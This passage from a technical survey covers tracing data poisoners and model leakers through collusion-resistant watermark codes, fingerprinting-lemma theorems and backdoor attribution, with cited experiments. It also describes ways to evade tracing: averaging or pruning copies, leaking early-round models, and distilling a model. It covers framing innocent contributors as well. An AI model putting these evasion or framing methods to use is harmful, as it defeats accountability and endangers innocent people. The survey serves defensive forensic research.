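After finding a poisoned web page, an investigator still has to work out who wrote the poisoned part. Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits, and public code repositories usually record who made each change. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and flagging newly added text. They propose this as a defence, but it could also help with tracing by showing roughly when a comment appeared, and the site's own records might then identify the account. Some sites accept comments without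 a login, however, so there may be no account to find.

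## Collusion codes embedded in neural networks

An owner who marks each copy of a neural network or dataset can trace people who leak it, but this doesn't identify people who poison it. The proofs behind fingerprinting codes depend on conditions that a neural network may not meet. Experiments with marked models show how far it meets them, so they are still relevant to poisoning. The two conditions most in doubt are the marking assumption and the independence of innocent recipients' codewords from the leaked copy.

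### Marks in weights and marks in answers

A model's owner can put a watermark in the model's weights or in its answers to secret inputs. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) puts both kinds in the same small network, which recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST.

For the weight mark, they treated the 73,728 weights of one layer as a single list, w, and multiplied it by a secret random matrix, D, to get 1,000 numbers. Each user j has a direction s_j in this 1,000-dimensional space, at right angles to everyone else's. An extra term in the training loss turns the copy's list of numbers towards its user's direction. To read the mark, the owner calculates

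r_j = (wᵀ D s_j) / ‖wᵀ D‖,

which is close to 1 for the user who received the copy and close to 0 for everyone else. If c colluders average their weights, the result lies midway between their directions, and each of them has an expected r_j of 1/√c. That is 0.71 for two colluders and 0.41 for six, so the owner can hope to identify the whole coalition. (These are orthogonal codes, which are simpler than Tardos's.)

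The owner needs the weights to read this mark, and a thief who only sells access to the model won't reveal them. The owner can read the other mark by querying the model. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González created 1,000 secret images (random noise in most tests) and trained each copy of the model to assign them its own list of labels. The lists came from a version of Tardos's code with ten symbols, one for each digit. An investigator submits the images one at a time, adds up a Tardos score for each user, and stops as soon as one user's score passes the threshold.

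Because all users share the same images, finding one leaker among 100 users took 18 queries on average, compared with about 600 if each user had separate images. With fewer queries, a thief is less likely to notice the images and retrain the model to change its outputs for them.

### How merging can break a shared mark

Colluders can average their copies weight by weight, or build a new model by taking whole layers at random from different copies. They can then train the result further or prune it by setting its least important weights to zero. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out in the BlackCATT paper that averaging needs no training data and very little computation, and that the merged model remains accurate.

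Unlike a film, a network has no separate scenes that colluders can leave alone. Each answer depends on many weights at once, and averaging changes every weight that differs between the copies. A tiny made-up network shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For an input of 1:

| | a | b | Result | Answer |
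|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | cat |
| Copy 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | cat |
| Average | 1 | −1 | −1 | dog |

Both copies answer "cat", but their average answers "dog". The colluders have changed a symbol they shared without knowing it was there.

Weight marks are safer against averaging. If each bit is the sign of a weighted sum of the model's weights, averaging the copies also averages their sums, so a sum that is positive in every copy stays positive. Combining layers from different copies can still break such a mark. For example, two layers might contribute 3 and −1 to the sum in one copy and −1 and 3 in the other. Both copies have a sum of 2, but a model that takes the layer contributing −1 from each copy has a sum of −2, flipping the bit.

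### Tardos codes in a small network

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured how often merging breaks the marking assumption for answers. They trained 100 copies, merged random groups by averaging, and counted the secret images to which the merged model gave a label that none of the colluders had been assigned:

| After merging | One user | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
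| Further training | 2.3% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Pruning 80% of the weights | 19.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The marking assumption failed in every merged model, but the investigator still caught at least one colluder in every test by using more images. This supports using the code in networks even when the assumption holds only approximately.

However, tracing worked only when all the copies started training from the same initial weights and the secret images looked different from the training data. When the secret images were ordinary digits, merged models tended to give the correct digit instead of a colluder's label.

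*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) then tested both marks in federated training with 100 data owners. In each round, ten owners calculated gradients on their own marked copies. The server averaged these gradients, applied the average to all 100 copies, and trained each copy on its marks again.

The weight marks held up well. Even when six colluders averaged their copies and pruned 80% of the result, a threshold of 0.11 for r_j identified all six without accusing anyone else. But the answer marks largely stopped working. The table shows how often the investigator failed to identify any colluder in 500 random trials:

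| After merging | One leaker | Two colluders | Six colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 0 | 497 | 500 |
| Further training | 421 | 438 | 500 |
| Pruning | 359 | 412 | 500 |

Each copy still gave the right labels to its secret images, so testing the copies one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Averaging destroyed the labels, most likely because very few neurons stored them. The gradients came from copies with different marks, which disturbed the neurons that mattered for reading digits and left the labels stored in weaker ones.

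Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González fixed this with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training so the network can't rely on just a few. With dropout, the investigator caught a colluder in every trial. Their later paper, *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, found that the weights of copies marked in the ordinary way differed much more from one another than those of unmarked copies. Shrinking the weights that varied most between copies usually reduced the number of queries needed, though it helped less if the colluders trained the merged model further.

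### BlackCATT: practising the collusion in advance

All these tests used a small network and an easy task, and dropout did not protect larger networks. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues designed BlackCATT, published in February 2026, to make answer marks work in larger networks. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, usually with 20 data owners and 250 secret images. Ordinary marking identified a single leaker about as well as BlackCATT but failed when owners colluded.

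Ordinary marking trains each copy on its own labels and does nothing to control what happens when copies are averaged. BlackCATT's server has all the copies, so it can try out collusions during training. For each owner j, it picks five other owners, averages j's copy with each of theirs, and trains j's copy to reduce

L_j = CE(W_j, θ_j) + 0.1 × Σ_m min[CE(W_j, θ_jm), CE(W_m, θ_jm)].

Here θ_j stands for the parameters of j's copy, θ_jm for the average of j's and m's copies, and W_j for the secret images with j's labels. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier. The first term trains the copy to output its own labels. The second trains the merged model to answer like one of the two colluders, whichever it already resembles more.

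The server also slightly changes the pixels of the secret images so that small differences between copies are enough to produce different labels. In some networks, the marked copies drift so far apart that the owners' updates no longer suit all of them. For these networks, the server trains all the copies to produce similar outputs on 500 unrelated pictures, such as paintings.

The next table shows how often BlackCATT failed to identify any colluder after the colluders averaged their copies of the model. Colluders may leak a model before training ends, so the table includes earlier versions, all tested with the final set of secret images.

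| Dataset | Round of the leak | Model's accuracy | Pairs missed | Groups of five missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,500 (final) | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,500 (final) | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

BlackCATT caught every tested pair that leaked the final model. But colluders could usually escape by instead leaking the model from round 250, which was only about one percentage point less accurate. A server that kept the secret images from that round would do better on CIFAR-100, missing 8% of pairs, but it would still miss 82% of groups of five. The investigator also wouldn't know which round's images to use.

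BlackCATT worked almost as well when colluders mixed layers, even though the server had trained only against averaging. If the colluders also pruned the merged model and trained it on their own data, BlackCATT was still likely to identify up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100.

These results show that a server can train a network to follow the marking assumption closely enough for tracing. They don't show that networks follow it without such training, and the failure of ordinary marking suggests that large ones don't. A server looking for poisoners can't use this method, because it would have to train the network with a trigger it doesn't yet know.

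BlackCATT may also undermine the independence of innocent owners' codewords. The server adjusts the images to suit the labels, so an image may start to resemble a particular class. A model that never learned the marks might then give the image that class's label, which would raise the score of any innocent owner who had been assigned that label.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that a version of the code in which all labels were about equally common led to false accusations of particular owners. This happened mainly after colluders had pruned and retrained a merged model, which removed most of the marks and restored the model's normal tendencies. The version the researchers adopted, which varies the biases more, produced no false accusations at the intended limit of one in a million per owner.

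That limit is too low to check by experiment, so they also ran tests with a limit of 10%. They accused an innocent owner in at most 4.2% of collusions and in 8.4% of tests on 250 unrelated models. Independence therefore seems to hold well enough for the 20 to 60 owners they tried, but the code's proof no longer guarantees it.

The experiments tested only classifiers and gave every owner a similar mix of data. BlackCATT also requires a trustworthy server, since a dishonest one could help the colluders.

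### ZK-Trace: two ways to store a binary code

*ZK-Trace*, which Karim and colleagues completed in September 2026, protects a model that monitoring stations use to recognise interference with satellite navigation. If a station leaked its copy, an attacker could study it to find out which kinds of jamming it misses. Karim and colleagues store a binary Tardos code in two ways, both of which require access to the inside of the leaked model:

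- The weight mark has 512 bits. Each is the sign of a weighted sum of 4,800 scaling parameters spread across the network. They designed it for two colluders.
- The feature mark has 2,048 bits. Each is the sign of a weighted sum of the features that the network calculates for a fixed test input. They designed it for three colluders.

The server adds these marks after federated training, just before it sends out the copies, so other owners' updates can't disturb them. The marks reduce a copy's accuracy by about four to six percentage points.

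Karim and colleagues tested the system on recordings of real interference divided among simulated stations, and on CIFAR-10. With the weight mark, they identified every single leaker without accusing anyone else, in 100 out of 100 trials per dataset with ten clients and 400 out of 400 with 40. They then averaged the copies of random coalitions among the ten clients. The table gives the share of coalitions in which they accused at least one colluder and nobody innocent:

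| Mark | Dataset | Two colluders | Three colluders | Eight colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Interference | 100% | 95% | 15% |
| Weight | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Feature | Interference | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Feature | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The feature mark also traced every coalition of five. With 40 clients, the weight mark traced all the tested coalitions of two and three, but only 70% of coalitions of five on the interference data and 20% on CIFAR-10. Neither mark led to a false accusation in any of these tests.

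The length formula for Tardos's code explains much of this pattern. With ten clients and a 0.1% chance of any false accusation, 512 bits should be enough for about 3.4 colluders if there are no reading errors, and 2,048 bits for about 6.7. The feature mark should therefore work beyond the three colluders it was designed for. This suggests that the relationship between code length and coalition size also holds in neural networks, at least roughly.

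Reading errors explain why the weight mark begins to fail at three colluders. When two colluders had the same bit, the averaged model had the wrong bit 11.2% of the time on the interference data and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. This breaks the marking assumption, but averaging doesn't seem to be the cause, because the server had already failed to embed about 12% and 15% of the bits properly in single copies. If the errors were independent, the code would need to be about 66% longer for the interference data and 93% longer for CIFAR-10.

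Karim and colleagues also proved that the 512-bit code would miss fewer than 1% of pairs if each bit had an independent 4% chance of being wrong. The measured bit error rates are about three times the assumed 4%, so only the experiments support the claim that the weight mark catches pairs.

The protection for innocent clients is better supported. Before accusing anyone, the investigator can use the bits recovered from the leaked model to calculate an upper limit on the chance that any innocent client's random codeword would score above the threshold. An accusation is certified only if the total risk for the investigation is at most one in 1,000. The calculation requires only that innocent codewords are independent of the leaked model, which is reasonable when the server assigns them at random. It holds regardless of how the colluders merged their copies or which of the recovered bits are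 wrong.

With this stricter rule, Karim and colleagues tested every pair of clients in 16 trained systems. They traced 712 of the 720 pairs and accused no innocent clients. A DeepMarks-style code, based on an earlier system that assumes the owner can read every bit correctly, led to false accusations in half of the coalitions they tried.

A leaker can still avoid being traced by training a new network to imitate the marked one. This removed the weight mark. The feature mark survived in all 20 runs where the new network copied the old one's internal features, but in none of the runs where it copied only the outputs. Colluders who imitate a model in this way need not keep any part of it intact, so no rule about shared symbols can constrain them.

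### Marks in a shared dataset

A distributor can also mark training data. *DataDetective* (Wegerhoff, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) gives each recipient a different version of an image dataset. All versions contain the same triggers, such as a baseball, a Swiss flag or a bee, which an image generator adds to some of the pictures. The false labels on those pictures depend on the recipient. If someone leaks the dataset and a third party trains a model on it, the distributor tests the model on each trigger and compares its predictions with the false labels assigned to each recipient. Three triggers and ten classes are enough to distinguish 1,000 recipients.

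Wegerhoff and colleagues identified the leaker every time with only 1% of the data marked, and the marks reduced the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points. Of the systems in this section, theirs is the closest to poisoning because the codeword must pass from the data into a model that somebody else trains. The result supports the assumption in coded training that a backdoor appears reliably in models trained on poisoned data. However, one distributor controlled all the marked images, so the result doesn't show what happens when several poisoners each supply a small share.

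These lists are not a collusion-resistant code, since two recipients' lists can differ by only one label. Suppose the first recipient's list is "cat" for the baseball and "dog" for the flag, and the second's is the reverse. If they combine their datasets, the data will contain both labels for each trigger, and a model trained on it might learn "cat" for both triggers, which could be an innocent third recipient's list. A Tardos code would make this very unlikely but would need far more triggers. By the earlier estimate, a binary code for two colluders among 1,000 recipients would need about 227 triggers, each with its own set of altered images.

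## Tracing theorems for accurate statistics and learners

In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that a table of averages can reveal who took part in a medical study. Genetic studies used to publish how common each of many DNA variants was among patients with a disease. Anyone who had a person's DNA, and similar figures for the general population, could use such a table to tell whether that person was one of the patients. Dwork, Smith and colleagues report in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that this result surprised geneticists, and that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to such tables.

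The patients' DNA had no added marks, so their own data served as their codewords. Contributors' data plays the same role when an investigator tries to trace them from a finished model without a special training plan. For published averages and some simple kinds of learning, mathematicians have proved guarantees much like those for fingerprinting codes.

### The dataset as a coalition

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, treat everyone in the dataset as the coalition, so that c equals n, and the published result as the word they jointly produce. In this small example, three patients each have a record of four zeros and ones. The hospital publishes the share of patients with a 1 in each column, with an error of at most one-third:

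| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True share | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Published share | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rounded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone has a 1 in column 1, so the published share must be at least two-thirds, which rounds to 1. Everyone has a 0 in column 3, so that share must round to 0. In the other columns, rounding can give either symbol. The accuracy requirement therefore makes the hospital's rounded row satisfy the marking assumption, which film pirates satisfy because they can't find the marks they share.

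If the records are codewords from Tardos's code, the code's tracing rule can identify someone in the dataset from the published shares. This requires the number of columns, d, to be of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

Bun and colleagues used this result to find the limits of differential privacy. A method is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small number δ. An observer then learns very little from the outcome about whether a particular person took part.

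If a method's output can be traced successfully, the method can't be differentially private. *The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy*, a 2017 paper, gives a precise version of this result for random data. If a tracer wrongly flags an outsider 1% of the time and has a 99% chance of flagging at least 90% of the members, the method that produced the output can't be differentially private for any ε up to 4.4, if δ is negligible. Work by Bun and colleagues implies that publishing d averages both accurately and privately takes a dataset of at least about √d people, while accuracy alone takes about log d. For a million averages, that is roughly 1,000 people instead of 14, ignoring constant factors in both figures and logarithmic factors in the first.

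### The fingerprinting lemma

Dwork and colleagues proved that tracing also works for a much wider range of data than codewords from a secret code, which matters because real records are not such codewords. Their proof relies on a fingerprinting lemma, which states that an accurate result must be correlated with the data used to compute it.

The simplest case has one column, with −1 in place of 0. Draw a number p evenly between −1 and 1. Each of the n members then independently has a +1 with probability (1 + p)/2 and a −1 otherwise, so the population mean is p. The publisher sees the members' values x₁, …, xₙ but not p, and releases a number f(x) between −1 and 1. Assume that the expected value of f(x) is p, whatever p is. (The plain average of the data has this property.) The lemma states that

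E[f(x) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − p)] = 2/3.

The proof has four steps:

1. The probability of the value xᵢ is (1 + xᵢp)/2. Its derivative with respect to p is xᵢ/2, which equals the probability itself multiplied by (xᵢ − p)/(1 − p²). Substituting +1 and −1 for xᵢ confirms this.
2. The probability of the whole column is the product of the members' probabilities. By the product rule, its derivative is that product multiplied by Σᵢ (xᵢ − p)/(1 − p²).
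3. Let g(p) be the expected value of f(x) for a given p. This is a sum over all possible columns of f(x) times the column's probability. Differentiating it and multiplying by 1 − p² gives E[f(x) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − p)] = g′(p) · (1 − p²).
4. Since g(p) = p, the derivative g′(p) is 1. The average of p² between −1 and 1 is 1/3, so the average of 1 − p² is 2/3.

The third step holds for any f and is the calculation behind Tardos's code in different notation. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, explains informally why the correlation exists. If everybody in a column starts with +1 and the members are changed to −1 one at a time, an accurate result has to move from near 1 to near −1, so each change must move it by about 1/n or more on average.

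The published statistic doesn't have to be very accurate. If the expected value of f(x) is within α of p, the correlation is still at least 2/3 − α, so it is at least 1/6 even when α = 1/2.

### How many attributes tracing needs

The tracer scores each person using d independent attributes (columns). For each attribute, it multiplies the published figure by the difference between that person's value and the population mean, and then adds the results. According to the lemma, the scores of the n members have an expected total of 2d/3. Their average expected score is therefore 2d/(3n), and at least one member must have an expected score at or above that average.

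An outsider's data is independent of the published figures, so the expected score is 0 and the standard deviation is at most √d. The chance that an outsider scores above a threshold Z is at most exp(−Z²/2d). To limit this chance to ξ, the tracer sets the threshold at √(2d ln(1/ξ)). The average member reaches it when

√(2d ln(1/ξ)) = 2d/(3n), which gives d = 4.5 n² ln(1/ξ).

This estimate closely resembles the earlier one for Tardos's code, 4.93 c² ln(n/ε₁), with the number of attributes in place of the code length and the whole dataset as the coalition. The square appears for the same reason in both. With 100 members and a limit of one false accusation per million outsiders, tracing would need about 620,000 attributes. The estimate treats the members' total score as equal to its mean.

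A tracer often doesn't know the population means. Dwork and colleagues showed that the tracer can use the data of one randomly chosen outsider instead. The tracer checks whether the published figures match the suspect's data much better than the outsider's. By the calculation above, the noise this adds doubles the number of attributes needed.

The protection for outsiders requires only that the suspect and the reference person come from the same population, that their attributes are independent of each other, and that neither person's data influenced the result. It holds regardless of how accurate the published figures are.

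Catching a member also requires that the publisher be uncertain about the population means. If the publisher already knew them, it could publish them and ignore the dataset, and the accurate result would contain no trace of anyone. Tracing also fails if each mean is known to be either −1/2 or 1/2, because the publisher can release whichever value is closer to the sample average, and changing one person's data will almost never change the answer. The possible means have to be spread out smoothly, as they are when p is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

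Tardos's code avoids part of this problem because the distributor chooses the biases, so the result has to be correct only at positions where everyone agrees. *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory* (2026) quotes a lemma of this kind, which Peter and colleagues proved in 2024. The lemma requires only that the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1 when everyone has a 0 and at least 0.9 when everyone has a 1. The biases must again favour values near 0 and 1, and the guaranteed correlation falls from a constant to order 1/log n.

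These calculations assume that each member contributes one row of data. If a contributor supplies k of the n rows and all the rows are independent, the tracer can add up the k scores. The evidence grows in proportion to k and the noise only as √k, so tracing that contributor takes about 1/k as many attributes. The tracer loses this advantage if the contributor splits the rows among k accounts.

### One member or all of them

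A publisher can make most members untraceable by publishing only the average of a small random sample of them. A sample of about 1/α² people is enough for an error of α, and the average does not depend on anyone else's data. Therefore, no tracer is guaranteed to find more than about 1/α² members for every accurate method.

Dwork and colleagues proved that a tracer can always find on the order of 1/α² members, where α is the error. Ignoring constants, the tracer needs about α²n² attributes and log(n)/α² reference people. The constants matter, because with evenly distributed means and an error of 0.01, the proof guarantees only about 17 members, although 1/α² is 10,000.

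The tracer can find every member if the publisher treats everyone alike, so that the figures depend only on the exact averages. Similarly, the tracer could find every colluder when the colluders averaged their copies with equal weight.

Publishing the exact averages makes tracing easier still if the tracer has about n reference people. The tracer can subtract their average, which is a good estimate of the population mean, from the published figures. The differences are only about 1/√n in size, which reduces the noise in an outsider's score from √d to √(d/n). The average member's score stays on the order of d/n, so tracing needs about n attributes instead of n².

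### Learners that reveal their examples

Training is also a computation on a dataset, and an accurate model can reveal its training examples in the same way. The theorems concern stochastic convex optimisation, such as linear or logistic regression, in which a learner chooses parameters to minimise a bowl-shaped loss. The learner sees n random examples from an unknown distribution. Its error, α, is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest possible expected loss.

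A simple learning problem shows the connection between learning and published averages. Suppose each example is a vector z, the parameters θ are a vector of length at most 1, and the loss is −⟨θ, z⟩. The θ that minimizes the expected loss points in the direction of the population mean, so a learner that is accurate for every distribution must produce parameters correlated with that mean. The fingerprinting lemma implies that these parameters are also correlated with the training examples.

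*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game. A contestant trains a model and shows an adversary either a training example or a new one, and the adversary must tell which it is while rarely mistaking a new example for a training one. The paper constructs a problem in which, for every accurate learner, there is a distribution that lets the adversary recognise on the order of 1/α² training examples. If the loss also curves upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the number is of order 1/α. Both numbers match the amount of data needed to learn, so a learner that uses no more data than necessary must reveal a constant fraction of it.

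*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) extended this result and reduced the number of parameters it requires. A learner is (ξ, m)-traceable if a tracer can flag at least m of its training examples on average while flagging a new example with probability at most ξ. The paper's results depend on how one measures the length of a parameter vector. The table uses the r-th root of the sum of the r-th powers of the entries' absolute values, so r = 2 gives ordinary length. It omits constant factors, and d is the number of parameters.

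| r | Examples that are traceable | Largest error α for which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(d)/α² | d^0.49 / (n√ln(1/ξ)) |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1/α² | √d / (n√ln(1/ξ)) |
| 2 or more | 1/α^r | (d / (n² ln(1/ξ)))^(1/r) |

For ordinary length and 10,000 examples, the smallest possible error is about 0.01. At that error, a constant fraction of the examples must be traceable if the model has at least about n ln(1/ξ) parameters. At an error of 0.1, only about 100 examples must be traceable, and this guarantee requires about 100 times as many parameters.

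When r is between 1 and 2, the largest error in the table is, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest that a differentially private learner can achieve. A learner that accepts a larger error can protect every example, but one that achieves a smaller error with as little data as possible must reveal a constant fraction of its examples.

Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, studied an observer who sees much less than the model's parameters. The examples come in n pairs, and a coin toss decides which example in each pair the learner trains on. The observer sees only the difference in the model's loss between the two. For a class of linear models that includes regularised logistic regression, every accurate learner that uses as little data as possible still reveals on the order of n bits about the coin tosses, in the worst case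 over a family of distributions. This result requires the number of parameters to be at least proportional to n.

If random noise of size τ blurs the differences, the information scales as 1/(1 + (τ/α)²). Apart from constants, noise as large as the learner's error removes only about half of it, and noise ten times as large removes about 99%. This could matter to an investigator who can measure a model's losses but not inspect its parameters. However, the constants are far from practical. In one case Yueksel works out, the proof guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair.

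### Why the theorems don't cover every model

These theorems show only that, for some problems, every accurate learner must reveal its data. In those problems, the data has many independent or nearly independent attributes whose means the learner doesn't know. Yueksel points out that a learner that only has to be accurate on a single distribution doesn't have to reveal anything, because it could always output the best parameters for that distribution without looking at the data.

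Classification is an exception. Voitovych and colleagues show that for classifiers of limited complexity, the number of traceable examples need not grow in proportion to the dataset size, n. It can stay below roughly v · log² n, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of labels the classifiers can produce. One such class splits numbers at a single cut-off, for example to separate high from low blood pressure readings. Its VC dimension is 1, and the number of traceable examples can stay below a constant however large the dataset grows. No differentially private method can learn this class in general, so a problem can be too hard to learn privately even when a learner need not reveal much of its data.

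None of these papers proves an equivalent theorem for deep neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped. Experiments have shown that networks often memorise training examples, and Voitovych and colleagues note a similarity to their own results. When r is between 1 and 2, their best tracer depends only on the loss function, as successful attacks on networks often do. But an attack that works in experiments doesn't prove that every accurate network must reveal its data.

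### Presence and responsibility

Even if a tracing theorem held for neural networks, the tracer would identify only whose data went into the model, which a model owner looking for poisoners usually knows already. If 100 people contributed and three of them planted a backdoor, a perfect tracer of this kind would flag all 100.

The guarantee against false accusations protects people outside the dataset, whose data had no influence on the result. In a poisoning investigation, as in coded training, the innocent people are the other 97 contributors, whose data helped shape the model. If all 100 records came from the same population and the learner treated them alike, the honest contributors would have the same expected score as the poisoners.

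Evidence of presence is still useful when the training record is missing or disputed. For instance, it might show that a suspicious web page was in a model's training data. An investigator would then need other evidence, such as UTrace's responsibility scores, to connect the page with the backdoor.

The lemma is hard to apply to the poisoners alone, with the model's responses to triggers as the published result. Even if honest data had no effect on these responses, and each response accurately reflected the average of the poisoners' labels for that trigger, the formula above implies that finding one of two colluders with a false accusation rate of one in a million per person would take about 250 independent triggers. A backdoor with one trigger and one false label provides only one attribute. The lemma also averages over randomly drawn means, whereas the attackers choose their labels themselves.

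The definition of differential privacy leads to a weak statement about responsibility. Suppose ten poisoners raise the chance that a trained model has a backdoor from 0.1% to 99%, and someone replaces their data with honest data, one contributor at a time. Together the replacements reduce the chance by a factor of 990, so at least one must reduce it by a factor of about two or more. With 250 poisoners, the guaranteed factor is only about 1.03. The calculation doesn't show which replacement makes the difference, and if the poisoners contributed duplicate data, the answer depends on the order in which it is replaced.

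The same reasoning shows that private training limits a small coalition's influence. If training protects each contributor's whole dataset with an ε of 0.1 and a negligible δ, ten poisoners can raise the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to at most about 0.27%. The same protection would also make it much harder to trace any contributor from the model.

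## False accusations, framing and multiple accounts

A tracing method can correctly identify the data behind a backdoor and still lead to a false accusation. The contributor may have supplied the data in good faith, or someone else may have fabricated the evidence or taken over the contributor's account.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions. To show this, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet. Models trained on the edited photographs became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. The photographs were fairly realistic and their labels were still correct, so an honest contributor with many pictures of cats in hats could have supplied similar data.

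An attacker can sometimes make a model misclassify an image without changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to an image makes a model more likely to classify it as a deer.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, some that the trigger is small, and some that the poison makes the model worse at its normal task. Levine and Feizi's defence, a vote among separate models, assumes that models can learn well from features that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many important features are rare.

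An investigator who starts from a misclassified input has an advantage over these defences, because the input already contains the trigger. But finding the data behind a trigger doesn't show that anyone planted it. If someone fools a classifier with a tennis ball, tracing may lead to people who supplied legitimate photographs of tennis balls.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

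Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure strength by the effect of one more training example. Write g(k) for the model's average confidence in the labels of examples with a certain feature, when k other examples with that feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

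The assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of examples. If one of those features were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the weaker one instead.

They estimate strength with datamodels, the regressions on random subsets described earlier. They prove that if the trigger is stronger by a large enough margin and the regressions are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the only solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly takes too long, so they use an approximate search that scores each example.

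The researchers tested the method on eight CIFAR-10 attacks, training 100,000 models for each. The assumption held in seven. In the other, 5% of the images carried the trigger and each model trained on half the data, which included about 1,250 poisoned images. With that many, one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers could recognise the problem only because they had planted the poison themselves.

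In one test with 750 poisoned images, the researchers removed the 5,000 images with the highest scores and retrained the model. Its accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. But at least 4,250 of the removed images were clean. Losing them is acceptable when the goal is a working model, but nobody could justify accusing everyone who supplied one.

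### Why rare honest data looks suspicious

Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. If one breeder supplied most of the photographs, the model's behaviour on that breed would depend on a few examples from one source, as a backdoor does.

Other tracing methods may have the same problem. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* that many attribution methods tend to give outliers high scores. Finding outliers was one of the earliest uses of influence functions in statistics. An honest hospital with unusual patients or an old scanner may therefore score higher than one with typical data.

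FLForensics gives each client a second score, for an input without the trigger, which protects honest clients who have many pictures of cats. If the trigger is a hat, this score may not protect an honest client who has the usual number of cat pictures but whose cats all wear hats. That client could have a high score for a picture with a hat and an ordinary score for random noise, which is the pattern FLForensics uses to identify attackers.

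### How often an accused contributor is guilty

Even a tracer with a low error rate can accuse nearly as many innocent people as guilty ones, because most contributors are innocent. Suppose that three of 1,000 contributors planted a backdoor. A tracer catches each guilty person half the time and wrongly accuses each innocent person with probability 0.1%. On average it accuses

3 × 0.5 = 1.5 guilty people and 997 × 0.001 ≈ 1 innocent person.

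About 60% of the people the tracing method accuses are guilty. If the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accusing at least one innocent person.

The result depends heavily on the number of contributors, the error rate and whether there was an attack at all. The table keeps three attackers and a 50% chance of catching each one, and gives averages per investigation:

| Case | Guilty people accused | Innocent people accused | Share of accused who are guilty |
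|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contributors, 0.1% error rate | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 10,000 contributors, 0.1% error rate | 1.5 | 10.0 | 13% |
| 1,000 contributors, 0.01% error rate | 1.5 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 1,000 contributors, 0.1% error rate, but only one report in ten involves an attack | 0.15 | 1.0 | 13% |

An investigator could ask for a second misclassified input and accuse only people whom the tracer flags both times. If the tracer's errors were independent, this would reduce the expected number of innocent people accused in the first case from one to about 0.001, while catching 0.75 guilty people on average. But the tracer's errors about a contributor with rare data are not independent. If that data resembles the trigger, it will probably produce a high score both times. Separate evidence, such as false labels in the contributor's data, would be more useful than a second score.

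### False reports and manipulated scores

UTrace relies on clients to report misclassified inputs. Rose and colleagues assume that these clients are honest, but acknowledge that a malicious client could flood the service with reports or try to incriminate a particular data owner.

Random reports could be enough to push an innocent owner past the threshold. If the owner has a 0.1% chance of passing it for any ordinary mistake, 1,000 unrelated mistakes give about a 63% chance of passing it at least once. A client who knows what the owner's data looks like could choose similar inputs and would probably need far fewer reports.

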